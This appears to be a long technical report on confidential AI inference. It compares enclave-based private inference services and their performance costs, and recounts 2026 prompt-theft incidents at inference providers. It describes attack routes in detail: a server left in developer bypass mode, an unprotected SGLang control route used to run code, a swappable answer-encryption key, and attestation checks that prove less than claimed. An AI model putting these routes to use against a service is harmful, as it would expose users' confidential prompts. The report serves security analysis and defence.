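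When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the KV cache has to pass through both CPUs because NVIDIA blocks direct transfers, and these copies can't be sped up with pinned memory. At the 3 GB per second that Chrapek and colleagues cite for confidential H100 machines, the hospital's 2.6 GB cache would take about 0.9 seconds to transfer, compared with 0.07 seconds at the unprotected rate. Decode can't start until the cache arrives, so the doctor would wait longer for the summary to begin.

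### Loading 140 GB of weights

A server has to copy the model's weights to the GPU before it can answer requests. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, which fits on one B200. The copy time depends on which measured speed of the encrypted link applies.

| Measurement | Speed in GB per second | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, protection off | 51.6 | 2.7 seconds |
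| Asad and Grunseid, B200, protection on, test of transfer sizes | About 10 | 14 seconds |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, protection on, comparison with the unprotected link | 3.5 | 40 seconds |
| Verma and Drean, B300, protection on, pinned memory | 4 to 11 | 13 to 35 seconds |
| Verma and Drean, B300, protection on, ordinary memory | 15.0 | 9.3 seconds |

Asad and Grunseid don't explain why their two protected figures differ by almost a factor of three. The type of memory may partly explain the difference, since Verma and Drean's results for pinned memory cover nearly the same range. An operator should measure the loading speed of its own software before planning around either figure.

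Storage can be the bottleneck instead of the encrypted link. If storage supplies the weights at 5 GB per second, reading them takes 28 seconds, and a 10 GB per second link to the GPU adds little to that as long as reading and copying overlap. Dividing the model among several GPUs can also shorten the copy, because each GPU has its own encrypted session. With four GPUs at 10 GB per second each, the copy would take 3.5 seconds if the CPU and storage could keep up.

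Even a 40-second delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but the delays add up when a server changes models often.

### Swapping models on one GPU

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this case on a virtual machine with one H100. Requests arrived for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The GPU held only one model at a time, so the server had to unload the current model and load the new one whenever it answered a request for a different model.

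Each run lasted 20 minutes. Requests arrived at irregular intervals, in bursts, or at a rate that rose and then fell. The server grouped them into batches using one of four scheduling methods, such as waiting for a full batch or sending a smaller one when a deadline was near. The deadlines were 40, 60 and 80 seconds, which suit background work better than live chat.

Protection reduced the server's throughput by about 31 to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, the protected server completed about 50% of requests in time, compared with about 70% for the unprotected one. With an 80-second deadline, both completed more than 90%.

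Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute the gap to loading models onto the GPU. Once loaded, a model processed requests at about the same rate with or without protection. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference, mostly because it was waiting for models to load.

The experiment overstates the penalty many operators would see. The three models total about 60 GB, so an operator could have kept all of them on the 80 GB GPU, with some room left for the KV cache. Each answer was also only 50 tokens long, so the GPU did little work between swaps. The result applies best to a service that offers many rarely used models and can't give each its own GPU. Such a service can reduce the penalty by letting requests for one model accumulate before switching, but users then wait longer.

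### Adding and updating machines

When traffic rises, both ordinary and confidential services start more servers, but each new confidential server must also pass attestation and obtain the key to the weights. Attestation took 2 to 3.3 seconds in *OpenPcc*, so loading a large model may well take longer. An operator that expects sudden peaks can keep spare servers running with the model already loaded.

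Operators normally share a GPU among programs with Multi-Process Service, or divide it into isolated slices with Multi-Instance GPU. NVIDIA supports neither in confidential mode, so two small models in separate enclaves need two GPUs, which can waste hardware.

NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down its connection to a GPU when no program is using it. In confidential mode, this destroys the encryption keys, and the GPU can't open a new session until someone resets it. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to switch on persistence mode, which keeps the driver connected.

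Updates are harder because the inference server, driver and firmware depend more tightly on one another. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs, normally lets a program run with a somewhat older driver than the one it was built for. NVIDIA doesn't support this in confidential mode, so a new version of the inference server may need a new driver. The driver also has to match the firmware, and NVIDIA publishes a list of supported combinations.

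An urgent patch also has to wait until someone approves its new measurement. To avoid an outage, the operator has to keep the old machines running while new ones start, unless the flaw is serious enough to require shutting the old ones down at once. An API customer does nothing during a patch and may never learn about it.

### Kubernetes and Confidential Containers

Many operators manage their servers with Kubernetes, which runs programs in units called pods. Ordinary pods share the host's operating system, so an administrator of the host can look inside them. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, puts each pod in its own confidential virtual machine.

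In NVIDIA's version, Kata Containers starts the virtual machine and connects the GPU to it. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the program itself, so the host never handles a readable copy. A fixed policy inside the virtual machine rejects unauthorized commands from the host, including `kubectl exec`, which engineers normally use to open a shell in a running pod.

The GPU belongs to the virtual machine, so NVIDIA tells operators not to install its driver on the host. Its list of components for confidential machines also leaves out the DCGM Exporter, which on ordinary machines sends GPU metrics to monitoring systems. An operator who wants GPU utilization on a dashboard has to collect it from inside the virtual machine.

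Engineers often pass settings to a program through environment variables, but whoever controls Kubernetes can change them. If one of these variables turns on detailed logging, an attacker could use it to make an approved program record the hospital's notes. NVIDIA recommends delivering sensitive settings as sealed secrets, which the key service releases only after attestation.

This software is new. An early-access version, described in NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, worked only with AMD processors and one GPU per container, and operators couldn't use it to upgrade an existing cluster. The first general release, in May 2026, added support for Intel processors and multi-GPU machines, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. Version 1.1.0 added support for the B300, according to NVIDIA's notes for that version. The security company Fortanix added support for the project on October 19,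 2026, according to *Fortanix Brings Confidential Computing to Kubernetes Pods* (Blake, 2026).

Confidential Containers must run directly on the physical host, because NVIDIA doesn't support it inside another virtual machine. A team that rents ordinary cloud virtual machines therefore can't install it on them, and needs either whole servers or a cloud service that runs the containers for it.

### Stored data, retrieval and agent tools

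So far the hospital has sent one prompt and received one answer. Many AI products also remember conversations, search documents and use outside tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a confidential service must also protect data from storage, caches and outside sources. An enclave around the model doesn't automatically protect that data.

| Feature | What a confidential service has to arrange | What an API customer does about it |
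|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations and files | Encryption with keys that only approved enclaves can obtain | Reads the retention terms |
| Prompt caching | A separate cache for each customer in protected memory | Usually nothing |
| Retrieval | Protection for the document index and search software | Uploads the documents |
| Web search | A rule for what may leave in a query | Switches it on |
| Agent tools | Protection for each tool, or a way to run it on the customer's side | Connects the tool |

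Stored conversations have to survive a restart, so the enclave must save them outside its own memory. Confidential Containers includes a component that encrypts stored data, but the host still controls the disk and can delete files or attach a different disk. The hospital could instead keep the conversation on its own computers and send it again with each question. That is simpler to protect, but the model has to process the whole conversation every time.

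Prompt caching normally avoids that work by keeping the KV cache for text that several requests begin with and reusing it. *OpenPcc* erases the cache after every request, so if a doctor asks five questions about the same notes, the server has to run five full prefills. A service could keep the cache on the GPU for one conversation, but it would then have to send every question to the same machine and would have less memory for other customers.

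With retrieval, the service searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The search query and the passages can reveal as much about a patient as the prompt does. If the database runs outside the enclave, its operator can read both. The hospital can avoid this by running the search on its own network and including the passages in the encrypted prompt.

Web search is harder to protect because the search company has to read the query to answer it. A query that combines a rare diagnosis with a small town could identify a patient. The service can turn search off, remove identifying details, or ask the doctor to approve each query. Search also requires the enclave to have an outside connection, which gives a faulty or malicious program another way to send data out.

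Agent tools, which let a model take actions such as looking up an appointment or sending an email, raise the same problem. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. When the model calls a tool on someone else's server, that server receives whatever the model puts in the request. To keep a tool call private, the enclave can send the request back to the hospital inside the encrypted answer, and the hospital's own software can run the tool and return the result in the next prompt. This works for an appointment database on the hospital's own network, but an email to an outside specialist still has to leave that network.

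## Who runs confidential inference, and how do their designs differ?

The organizations that run confidential inference differ mainly in how much of the system they make themselves. Apple and Google design the phone, its operating system and much of the hardware in the data center. Cohere trains its own models but depends on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA for chips. Small hosts such as Tinfoil and Phala run other organizations' open-weight models on commercially available hardware. A company that makes more of the system can lock down more of it, but its users then have fewer outside parties to check its claims.

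### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers. Small models on the device handle simple requests, and Private Cloud Compute handles the rest. At first Apple ran it only in its own data centers, on servers with chips of its own design. Apple also ran the certificate authority that vouched for those servers, so *OpenPcc* objects that the operator and the root of trust "are essentially the same party".

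Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system:

- Stateless computation: the server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits protect the data, not just company policy.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no override that would let them look inside a running server.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't pick out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
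- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the published software is the software in use.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use by agents. It runs Apple Foundation Models there, which Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini. The machines combine Intel processors with TDX, Google's Titan security chip and, according to NVIDIA, Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers keep running in parallel.

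These are largely parts any operator can rent, but Apple and Google added several layers. An ordinary confidential virtual machine treats the host's software as hostile and relies on the processor to keep it out. Apple doesn't rely on that isolation alone, because an attacker who controls the host might find a side channel, which leaks information indirectly, for example through the time an operation takes. Apple therefore counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and applies the same transparency rules to them.

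Apple also keeps a ledger, similar to a transparency log, of every Google Cloud machine in the fleet, so someone who bought a genuine Intel and NVIDIA server and tampered with it could not simply add it to the service. The attestation for any component that could leak user data must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen signing key should not be enough to fake it.

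Inside each machine, a separate process reads incoming network data, because an attacker could exploit that step with a malformed request. The system restarts the shared inference software often, so an intruder would soon lose access. The attested keys are in another confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input.

Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has signed, so Google hosts the service but can't change the program that reads the prompts. The user still has to trust Apple not to approve a harmful program. Apple has promised to publish every binary and give security researchers access to live machines in a research mode, which would make a harmful release harder to hide.

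*OpenPcc*'s objection applies less to the machines on Google Cloud, because Intel, NVIDIA and Google vouch for the hardware and Apple controls the software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work at Google, wrote that the platform meets Apple's security and transparency goals. But when Apple announced the new arrangement, it wrote that the system would move gradually toward the full set of protections during a summer preview.

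### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for personal data that it had previously processed on the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) gives audio, screen contents and end-to-end encrypted messages as examples. The service runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google's *Private AI Compute* announced the service's use for Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones.

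The security company NCC Group reviewed the system for Google. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a request travels through it.

1. The phone sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address. It identifies itself with an anonymous token instead of an account name.

2. The request reaches a frontend server in an AMD enclave. The phone's software already contains this server's public key, but the server doesn't have the private half. A separate Google service, Keystore, holds it.

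3. Keystore decrypts for the frontend only if the frontend shows a token from Borg Prime, the system that schedules every task in Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token only after it has checked the frontend's attestation.

4. The frontend passes the request to a second enclave, which chooses a TPU machine to run the model. A third enclave filters the answer before it returns to the phone. At each hop, both machines check each other's credentials.

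Google calls the TPU machines a hardened platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", though they lack a CPU-style enclave. They run only approved software, have no command shell and include Google's Titan chip. Google added the necessary hardware with Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU.

The hospital's proxy checks signatures from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. In the scheme Anderson and colleagues describe, the phone trusts a key, and Google's internal services decide which servers may use that key. A rogue administrator would have to defeat Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and each has its own safeguards against a single insider. But Google could instruct Borg Prime to issue a false token to a frontend that copies prompts. Anderson and colleagues conclude that outsiders could access user data only if Google, "as a whole organization", decides to allow it. They consider this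 unavoidable, since Google also builds the chips that process the data.

Google's description is sometimes a little stronger than the auditors'. Google says that people can't reach user data even in an emergency, but Anderson and colleagues say that Google removes user data from crash dumps "as much as possible" and requires two people to approve access to what remains.

### How much of Google's system outsiders can check

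*OpenPcc* argues that Google's privacy claims are hard to verify because the code is closed and nobody outside Google can inspect the binaries. Google cites its audit and a public ledger of the programs it runs.

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the audit between the spring and autumn of 2025, including 15 on the public report. They read the frontend's source code, examined the relay and the ledger, and tested the library that encrypts the phone's connection. They found that timing might reveal which user sent a request, though they rated this hard to exploit. They also found several weaknesses that could let an attacker overload parts of the system. They did not review the AMD enclave platform or the phone apps. The audit covered the system as it stood in 2025, and Google can change the code at any time.

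The ledger is meant to cover those later changes. Google publishes a digest of each server program, a short fingerprint like a measurement, before the program handles any traffic. An auditor who already has a copy of the program can confirm that it matches an entry, but people without a copy can't learn from the digest what the program does. As of November 2025, Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers, and to open more of its code and binaries to inspection, in future releases.

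*OpenPcc* is therefore mostly right, but it goes too far in saying that Google publishes no code. Oak, the library for encrypted sessions, is open source, and Anderson and colleagues name the exact version they reviewed. However, Oak only protects the connection to the server and doesn't show what the server does with a prompt. An outside team has read important parts of Google's code, which gives ordinary users a better safeguard than a promise, but they can't repeat the check. Apple publishes the programs themselves, so more people can look for problems.

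### WhatsApp and TikTok

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp. Meta can't normally read WhatsApp messages, because the phones at each end encrypt and decrypt them. If WhatsApp sent a conversation to an ordinary AI server to be summarized, Meta could read it there. Private Processing uses an enclave that is meant to prevent this. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* listed Meta, Apple and Google in December 2025 as companies that already had such a system in production. Like Apple and Google, Meta controls the app on the phone, so it can build in the attestation check without asking users to install anything else.

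Other large consumer companies are working on the same problem. In the talk *Private AI* (2026), TikTok engineers Sun and Guzzo describe using enclaves and signed attestation reports to keep infrastructure providers and employees from seeing prompts.

### OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic

A business that wants a private service from a leading model developer has few choices so far. OpenAI first presented its Private Inference service at a developer event on September 29, 2026, and announced on November 25 that it was testing the service with a small group of customers. According to Faisal, OpenAI lists the service as an alpha with an API preview, lets companies register interest through a form, is still adding confidential computing capacity, and has given no date for general release. 凤凰网 reports that Private Inference is one half of a product called Private Intelligence, and that the other half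 combines zero data retention with automated safety checks.

OpenAI says that customers' prompts and answers stay encrypted inside attested hardware and that outsiders can verify the protection. Neither news report names the processors or GPUs, or says whether outsiders can read the code. If OpenAI published only measurements and not the code, the hospital could tell that the program had changed but not what the program did.

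Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, from September 2026, is much better documented. Cohere says outsiders can rebuild the image from source, which would go further than anything Google offered in 2025 and further than Apple's publication of its images. The hospital could use this service now if one of Cohere's models is good enough for its summaries.

Anthropic has published design work but has no publicly known deployment. Its 2025 white paper with Pattern Labs explains how to build a confidential inference service and what could go wrong, and *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview without a working implementation. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* speculated in December 2025 that both OpenAI and Anthropic were building private clouds. This proved correct for OpenAI within a year.

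### Hosts of open-weight models

Smaller companies offered private inference to developers before OpenAI did. Their customers often want to run an open-weight model but lack the hardware or expertise, as one customer says on Tinfoil's website.

Tinfoil runs its service on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and can protect several GPUs together. In its own comparison, Tinfoil says that it and on-premises hosting offer "provable" zero data retention and that OpenAI does not. A design that Tinfoil worked on with Red Hat could let enclaves like Tinfoil's serve proprietary models.

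Phala and NEAR AI both build on the open-source framework dstack. Venice resells access, and Miller notes that its end-to-end encrypted service also depends on dstack. A flaw in dstack could therefore affect all three, so a customer who splits traffic between them for safety gets less independence than expected.

Before sending a request to Phala, the client's software checks the attestation of Phala's gateway. The gateway then passes the request to an enclave that runs the model, and returns a signed receipt with the answer.

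That second enclave may belong to another company. Phala's *Inférence privée* listed seven services behind the gateway in October 2026, including Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Fortanix and Phala's own. Customers get proof in the same format for all of them, which saves work. But the gateway also handles the request, so the hospital would have to trust its code as well as the code at the final host.

NEAR AI sells an API for developers and a chat product. Its founder, Illia Polosukhin, presents both as steps toward "user-owned AI" in BetaNews' *Near AI's confidential computing platform lets companies run AI models securely*. NEAR AI records each change to its approved software on a public blockchain, which serves as a transparency log.

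All these hosts use genuine enclaves, but customers can verify more about some than others. *Is private inference real yet?* graded several of them in May 2026. NEAR AI reached Stage 1 when customers used a particular client that refuses to connect after a software change until someone has reviewed the change. Phala's models, as sold through the reseller RedPill, stayed at Stage 0 because they ran on development images that let the operator log in from the host. The measured software included this login route, so the attestation was accurate, but the operator could still get in and no check by the client could fix that.

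### Clouds and other suppliers

Cloud companies mostly sell the parts and leave the customer to build the service. The customer rents a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, installs an inference server, and handles measurement, key release and updates. The customer also decides who holds the keys, which an API customer can't do.

InfoQ reports that Google Cloud opened a preview of confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU that costs less than the usual data center models. One of these GPUs is enough for a small model. The certificate company DigiCert offers independent attestation for customers who don't want to rely on Google to verify its own machines.

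The table summarizes the main designs as of early December 2026.

| Service | Hardware | Where the keys to the prompts are | What outsiders can inspect | Models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, or Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs at Google | At Google, in a separate confidential virtual machine | Published server programs, part of the source, live research machines | Apple's | In production on Apple chips; preview at Google from summer 2026 |
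| Google Private AI Compute | AMD enclaves and Google TPUs | Google's Keystore, for the phone's connection | An audit, fingerprints of programs, one open-source library | Gemini | In production |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Not named in news reports | Not described in news reports | OpenAI promises independent verification | OpenAI's | Alpha |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | AMD or Intel enclaves and NVIDIA GPUs | Attested enclaves | Source and reproducible builds, except some firmware | Cohere's | On sale |
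| Anthropic's design | Any suitable enclave | The enclave | The white paper | None | Described only |
| Phala | Intel enclaves and NVIDIA GPUs | The gateway's enclave | dstack's source, attestations, signed receipts | Open-weight | In production |
| NEAR AI | Intel enclaves and NVIDIA GPUs | A proxy in the enclave | dstack's source, attestations, a public record of releases | Open-weight | In production |
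| *OpenPcc* | Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 | The enclave | The prototype's source | Llama 3 8B | Research prototype |

### OpenPcc, an open design for ordinary hardware

A small team can't buy Apple's servers or Google's hardened TPUs. *OpenPcc*, a research project from June 2026, aimed to show that hardware on general sale could provide similar protection. It is unrelated to OpenPCC, an open standard from the company Confident Security whose name differs only in capitalization. InfoQ (2025) pointed developers to the standard's code on GitHub in November 2025.

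The research project's design has three parts. An inference node runs the vLLM server and the model in an Intel confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. A gateway chooses a node for each request and stores recent attestation results. A client on the user's computer does the checking and encryption described earlier.

Its threat model assumes that the attacker controls the whole data center, including the host operating system and administrator accounts. The attacker may be the company that runs the service, the cloud company it rents from, or both working together. Even if the attacker took the private key from a running node, the key would work only until that node restarted and made a new one.

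*OpenPcc* excludes several attacks from its threat model, including side channels, physical flaws in the chips, attempts to shut the service down, and prompts that trick the AI model. An attacker who controls the data center could well try the first two, and *OpenPcc* relies on Intel and NVIDIA to prevent them.

*OpenPcc* overstates two of its protections. It states that confidential mode encrypts the GPU's memory, but as explained earlier, an H100 keeps data there in plaintext and only blocks access to it. The paper also says the node should wipe each request's data before the answer leaves. For GPU memory, though, the paper says in its security analysis that the next request will overwrite the old data, so some of the hospital's notes might stay on the GPU until another request arrives.

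To measure the slowdown, the project ran Llama 3 8B in three ways on the same machine:

- vLLM alone, without protection
- vLLM behind the project's gateway, without protection
- the full system, with the gateway, the enclave and confidential mode

It tested 16 combinations of four prompt lengths, from 32 to 1,024 tokens, and four batch sizes, from 1 to 64. Every answer was 128 tokens long. Each result is the median of 50 requests, measured after 10 warm-up requests.

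The full system took a median of 6.73% longer to produce the first token than the unprotected server behind the gateway, across 16 combinations. The increase was below 10% in 11 of them. It was largest, at 28.9%, for a single request with a 32-token prompt, and below 1% for the longest prompts in large batches. Decode throughput fell by a median of 3.78%.

*OpenPcc* attributes the 28.9% to the attestation that the first request triggers. That seems unlikely, since one slow request would hardly change the median of 50 requests. The fixed delay on each GPU command would explain the same pattern.

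The gateway sometimes slowed inference far more than the encryption did. With 64 requests in a batch and 1,024-token prompts, vLLM alone produced about 63 tokens per second for each request. Adding the gateway, still without protection, reduced this to 26. *OpenPcc* attributes the drop to packing the data into messages and passing it through the gateway, and argues that any such service would have this overhead. But a production service that lost nearly 60% of its speed this way would probably rewrite that code. The protection might then cause a larger percentage slowdown, because it would be measured against a faster baseline.

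The comparison also can't separate the slowdown caused by *OpenPcc*'s own software from the slowdown caused by the chips, although the project says it does. The full system switches on both at once. A fourth run, with the enclave on but without the project's extra steps, would have separated them. The client, gateway and node were virtual machines on one physical server, so the results include no real network delay.

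*OpenPcc* rates itself and six earlier designs on seven properties and gives itself full marks on all seven, but its plans for future work list two as unfinished. The prototype has no relay, so the gateway can see the user's network address, and it starts from a standard Debian Linux image that outsiders can't rebuild bit for bit. It also has no transparency log and can't spread a model over several GPUs, which rules out the largest models.

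The ratings of other systems have problems too. The table gives Google full marks for separating the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, but the text criticizes Google for combining them. The table also gives Anthropic's design no credit for attestation, which the text says it provides. The explanations are more reliable than the scores. The six designs also don't include Confident Security's OpenPCC, Cohere, Tinfoil or the services built on dstack, so the claim to be the first open system of this kind is doubtful.

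Even so, the prototype shows that a small group can connect an Intel enclave, an NVIDIA GPU and a verifying client with software that other people can read, and that the result runs at close to normal speed for a small model. Turning the prototype into a service would require building the missing parts and keeping them up to date.

### How much traffic uses enclaves

Few developers choose a private host. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies through one account, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Miller estimated in November 2026 that providers that run only enclaves carried at most 0.5% of that, or about 125 billion tokens a day.

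Phala accounted for much of this traffic. It handled about 40 to 75 billion OpenRouter tokens a day in the month before November 11, or between 0.16% and 0.3% of the total. Its own page showed 41.6 billion for October 25, spread over ten models. OpenRouter then disconnected Phala after a security incident, and the traffic stopped. Phala lost most of its customers' requests because most of its private inference business had come through OpenRouter.

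OpenRouter's figures leave out the largest systems, because requests from iPhones, Pixel phones and WhatsApp don't pass through it. They also leave out companies that buy directly from Cohere. Google says its infrastructure can serve millions of queries per second, but that is a measure of capacity, not use. Apple hasn't disclosed how much capacity it has at Google Cloud. It is quite possible that most confidential inference already happens on behalf of phone users who never chose it, and that most developers, who have to opt in, do not.

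### What a large company can do that a small team can't

Apple and Google ship the verifying client as part of the phone's software, so they can update the phone and the servers together when a key or an accepted measurement changes. The hospital has to maintain its own proxy. A small host can't make customers run its client, even if the client is excellent.

Large companies can also change the hardware. Google extended its own security architecture to its TPUs because Private AI Compute needed it. A small host that finds a problem in NVIDIA's closed firmware has to report it and wait for NVIDIA to fix it. A small host would also find it hard to copy Apple's ledger of machines, because the owner of the servers has to record every one in the fleet, and a cloud company has little reason to do that for a small customer.

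Operators can collect some of the information that engineers lose when they can't look inside a server. Google does this with confidential federated analytics, in which open-source software in an enclave processes individual records and releases only anonymous statistics. These statistics won't help an engineer find the one note that caused a bad summary, but they may show that summaries of long notes fail more often than others. Building such a system is a large project in itself.

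Companies with more money also get more review. Google paid for its audit before the launch, and Apple pays outsiders who find flaws, while the smaller hosts rely mostly on volunteers.

A small team has one advantage over Apple, which is that it doesn't make its own chips. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA vouch for its machines without any special arrangement, whereas Apple had to bring in outside hardware to separate the operator from the chipmaker. The team can get most of what it needs by renting protected machines and using open-source software such as dstack or Confidential Containers, but it will still have to write its own release process, find someone to review the code, and persuade customers to run the check.

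## What can still expose a prompt?

A hospital's notes can leak in four ways even if the hospital buys a private service. Someone may read them before they reach the enclave, exploit a flaw in the software inside it, attack the hardware, or work out the subject of the notes from the pattern of encrypted traffic. Researchers have broken the hardware's security several times in the laboratory, but the thefts that came to light in 2026 happened outside enclaves or through the software inside them.

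### Fake secrets in two million prompts

Some of the best evidence about leaking prompts comes from the security company Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company's researchers put canary tokens into about two million prompts to AI services. Canary tokens are fake secrets planted to reveal that someone has read them. Each prompt contained a unique web link and login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone opened the link or tried the keys, Dragos could tell which prompt that person had read.

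Dragos sent the prompts between July and November 2026 and found break-ins at three inference providers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest break-in began in mid-July, but none of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. In the largest case, Dragos planted a couple of hundred keys during a few short periods in late October, each in one request to one provider. The attacker stole every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider rejected before a model ran. The attacker was therefore probably copying traffic where it first arrived, at a point like the gateway that decrypts the hospital's notes in an ordinary API.

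Some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," and this attacker copied the text while the provider was still handling it.

Prompts have also leaked without a break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller, and some sellers there turned on logging and kept what customers sent. These sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and one tried passwords found in two prompts. A routing company had been forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), requests sent through a reseller often pass through more than one forwarding company, each of which can read the full prompt and answer.

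Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero data retention. Prompts sent to American companies that resell the laboratory's models triggered the same activity, so customers could not avoid it by choosing an American host.

On November 24, MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, responded to OpenRouter's findings. It said its security monitoring had saved links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero data retention. MiniMax turned this off on the affected route and deleted the saved links. It said it found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked. A customer promised zero data retention would not have expected this monitoring, even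 if it had a reasonable purpose.

The study can only give a minimum, because a thief who read a patient's notes and ignored the keys would have left no trace. Its percentages also come from test prompts that contained tempting links, so they may not apply to ordinary traffic.

Most of these leaks involved services that didn't use an enclave. If the hospital had encrypted its notes to an attested enclave, an intruder at the gateway or a reseller with logging switched on would have collected ciphertext. If the approved program opened the links, an enclave would not have prevented it.

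### What OpenRouter did

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on November 22 that the marketplace had removed three providers and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model), in some cases as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

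OpenRouter is adapting the canary method so that it can keep testing providers. It is also checking whether providers pass requests on to other companies, and an endpoint that lost its zero-data-retention status must pass validation to get it back (杨, 2026, *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格*).

These tests should catch more providers that break their promises, but only after somebody has misused a prompt. The client checks attestation before sending anything.

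OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller says they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Phala's inclusion is surprising because it runs models only in enclaves.

### Phala's server in bypass mode

Miller reports that the server the attacker broke into at Phala was running in a developer bypass mode. Developers use such modes to test software without the full protection, but this server was handling customers' requests. The attacker also needed access to Phala's systems outside the enclave, and got it through Phala's monitoring dashboard.

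Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, summarizes Phala's own disclosure that an attacker could read inference requests even though the enclave hardware worked as designed. The enclave was therefore bypassed, and Miller concludes that it should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

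A client could have refused to use this server if the attestation covered the mode and the client's policy prohibited that mode. Customers who reached Phala through OpenRouter as an ordinary API probably didn't check this. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping test machines on a separate network and giving them no access to production keys or traffic.

Phala also had a security problem outside the enclave in June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the interface customers use to manage their confidential virtual machines. An attacker used the flaw to add a script to other customers' machines. The script ran before the main program and may have read the machines' decrypted settings, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Phala says in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that it fixed the flaw, reversed the changes and banned the accounts involved.

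The June attacker did not have to break the machines' memory encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud provider usually keeps administrative interfaces for stopping, copying and reconfiguring machines, even if its staff can't log in to those machines. An unauthorized change to a machine's start-up scripts should make the client's check fail, but only if the machine's measurement covers those scripts.

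### Venice's answer key

At Venice, the weakness was in the message format. As described earlier, the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the message, so Venice's server could replace it. If it did, the enclave would still encrypt the hospital's summary correctly, but with a key that let someone else read it.

This would also bypass the enclave. But KTibow reported a weakness in Venice's design, whereas attackers broke in at Phala and NEAR AI. Miller notes that Phala also kept this format as an older option alongside its current one. A provider that replaces a weak format therefore has to stop accepting the old one, or customers with outdated clients may keep using it.

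### NEAR AI's control route

NEAR AI's servers were running the approved software in enclaves when an attacker used a flaw in the inference server SGLang to run their own code on one machine, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026). On November 8, the attacker could have watched requests as that machine processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

From there, the attacker reached systems outside the enclaves. They downloaded account details for about 100 users. They also downloaded chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system without enclave protection. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened conversations or files stored in its chat product.

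Miller traces the break-in to two mistakes in NEAR AI's setup. SGLang has a control route for updating a model's weights, and data sent to that route can run as code. Operators are supposed to protect the route with an administrator password, but NEAR AI never set one. That left NEAR AI's proxy as the only barrier, and a flaw in the proxy let an outside request through. In its report, NEAR AI blames the SGLang vulnerability and doesn't mention the missing password or the proxy.

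The hardware worked as designed here too, but it only isolates an enclave from the rest of the machine, so it can't protect the prompts from code running inside the enclave. Attestation would not have revealed the attack to the hospital either, because a measurement records which program the machine loaded, and the attacker took over an approved program after it loaded.

NEAR AI updated all its inference servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. Other operators are safest if they remove control routes they don't need and put a password on the rest, even if a proxy already blocks outside traffic.

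An ordinary API that runs SGLang has the same risk. Orca Security found three other flaws in SGLang, two of which let an attacker run code without logging in. Those two affect servers that expose certain features to the network, including the one that splits prefill and decode between machines.

### Mistakes in the check itself

Even if nobody has broken into a service, it may pass a check that proves less than the customer thinks. Kang describes an audit of six enclave-based inference systems that found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification succeeded even though the model did not match or nobody had checked the generation settings. In others, there was no evidence that the attested CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

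That last gap could let a dishonest operator present a genuine report from a protected GPU while sending the hospital's notes to an unprotected one. The client therefore needs evidence that connects the two chips, as well as a valid signature from each.

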